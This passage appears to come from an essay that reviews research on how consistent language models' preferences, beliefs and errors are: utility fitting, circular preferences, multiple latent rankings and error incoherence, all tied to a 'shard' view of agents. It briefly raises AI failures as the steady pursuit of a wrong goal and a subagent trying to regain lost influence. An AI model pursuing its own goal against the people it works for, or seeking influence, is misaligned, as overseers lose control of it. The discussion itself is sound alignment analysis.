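Researchers have measured the consistency of language models in several ways, and the results differ a good deal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so that it prefers *x* to *y* with probability

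$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. Random choices would put a quarter of all triples of outcomes in a circle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

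*Utility Engineering* mostly relied on stated preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found fewer circular preferences in more capable models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models, but that these preferences failed to work as incentives. A ranking that appears only when someone asks for a comparison could come from something that activates only in that context.

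These methods also remove some action biases before they measure consistency. Several of the models that Wang and colleagues tested had a strong tendency to pick an option because of its position, whatever the option was, which is plainly an action bias. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias and removed it from their preference scores, and Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options. This makes sense if we want to know what a model prefers. But if we want to know how much of its behavior comes from preferences and how much from reflexes, we need to count the position bias too.

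Other tests are harder to pass. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set and added three better and three worse versions of each. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should prefer the better versions at least as strongly. The paper compared 100 of these sets with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often a model's preference never dropped as the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, because one small drop is enough to fail, but the results don't suggest that larger models are more consistent.

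In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should need $10 to accept the second in place of the first. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. But the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so their answers may reflect arithmetic and guesswork more than their own values.

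*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) may contain the test most relevant to shards. Transitivity was nearly perfect, at 0.957 or higher in every model. The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option shouldn't change how an agent ranks the first two. Context-dependent shards would be expected to violate this condition. For example, adding a box of chocolates to a menu could activate a sweet-shard, which would then also favor cake over salad. However, the study tested choices between portfolios, and it didn't trace the failures to anything inside the models.

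### Several rankings in one model

An agent with several internally consistent rankings can show circular preferences even without random noise. Suppose it has three rankings, A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and uses each a third of the time. It will choose A over B two times out of three, B over C two times out of three, and C over A two times out of three. Voting theorists have known this paradox for centuries. The circle arises because the agent uses one ranking at a time, and it would disappear if the agent added up the scores from all three.

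*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models for this pattern. If a model with one ranking and independent noise chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly all the models broke this rule more than a single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

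A statistical model with several rankings often predicted a language model's new choices better than one with a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices fitted the equivalent of about five equally common rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's fitted one. Gemma's preferences among jokes, however, fitted about three. These rankings could be shards that take turns, but Chawla and colleagues stress that they are describing behavior, not a mechanism. They also found several rankings on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes ranked Denver third among 50 cities by population and more often ranked it 41st. This looks like unstable knowledge rather than competing values, and some of the apparent conflicts in value may have the same cause.

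Beliefs can be inconsistent with one another too. By the law of total probability, the chance of arriving late must equal the chance of rain times the chance of being late in the rain, plus the chance of dry weather times the chance of being late when it's dry. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on this law and found that the least consistent was about 4.5 times worse than the most consistent. Persistent failures were tied to particular questions and did not depend on how long a model reasoned. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties share one set of probabilities, and a model with such failures doesn't have a single consistent set. But one inconsistent world model would fail in the same way as a separate world model for each shard.

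### Consistent errors and a hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether future AI failures will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like random accidents. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the total error into a consistent part (bias) and a part that changes from one attempt to the next (variance). Their measure of incoherence is

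$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A model can become less coherent by this measure even as it improves. If its squared bias falls from 8 to 1 while its variance stays at 2, its total error drops from 10 to 3, but its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 67%.

On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Size had a mixed effect, with larger models in the Qwen3 family more coherent on easy questions but no better or somewhat worse on the hardest ones. Averaging several attempts reduced the incoherence, though an AI acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. The leading models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, are all from 2025.

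Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistent, which seems to contradict this result. But they compared models with reasoning switched on and off, whereas the strongest effect in *The Hot Mess of AI* came from attempts that happened to run longer than usual on the same question. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in most of them, so unusually long reasoning may be a sign that a model is having trouble with the question.

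Critics in forum discussions point out that "coherence" can mean either how well an agent coordinates its parts relative to how well it could, or how much it can coordinate in total. Google was probably more coherent in the first sense when it had ten employees, but it can do far more now. An agent made of shards might likewise waste much of its effort on internal conflict and still plan better than everyone around it. So a high share of random errors is only limited reassurance about what such an agent could do.

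### The same score from different parts

Suppose three agents always choose juice over milk and milk over water. The first has reflexes trained by one consistent reward. The second has a planner that adds up its shards' bids with fixed weights. The third contains subagents that bargained long ago and have kept to the deal. All three would get a perfect score for consistency, as would an agent in which one shard had taken control of everything. To tell the first three apart, someone would have to spoil the juice or halve the weight of one shard's bids. The agent with reflexes would keep choosing the spoiled juice, at least at first, and a subagent might try to regain its lost influence.

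A poor score is just as hard to interpret, because it can have different causes. The child who loses stickers between the kitchen and the playroom has a shared planner with unstable weights. The cake robot has fixed rules and two owners who disagree about colors. A model that gives inconsistent answers about how big Denver is may have only one set of values but poor recall of facts about cities.
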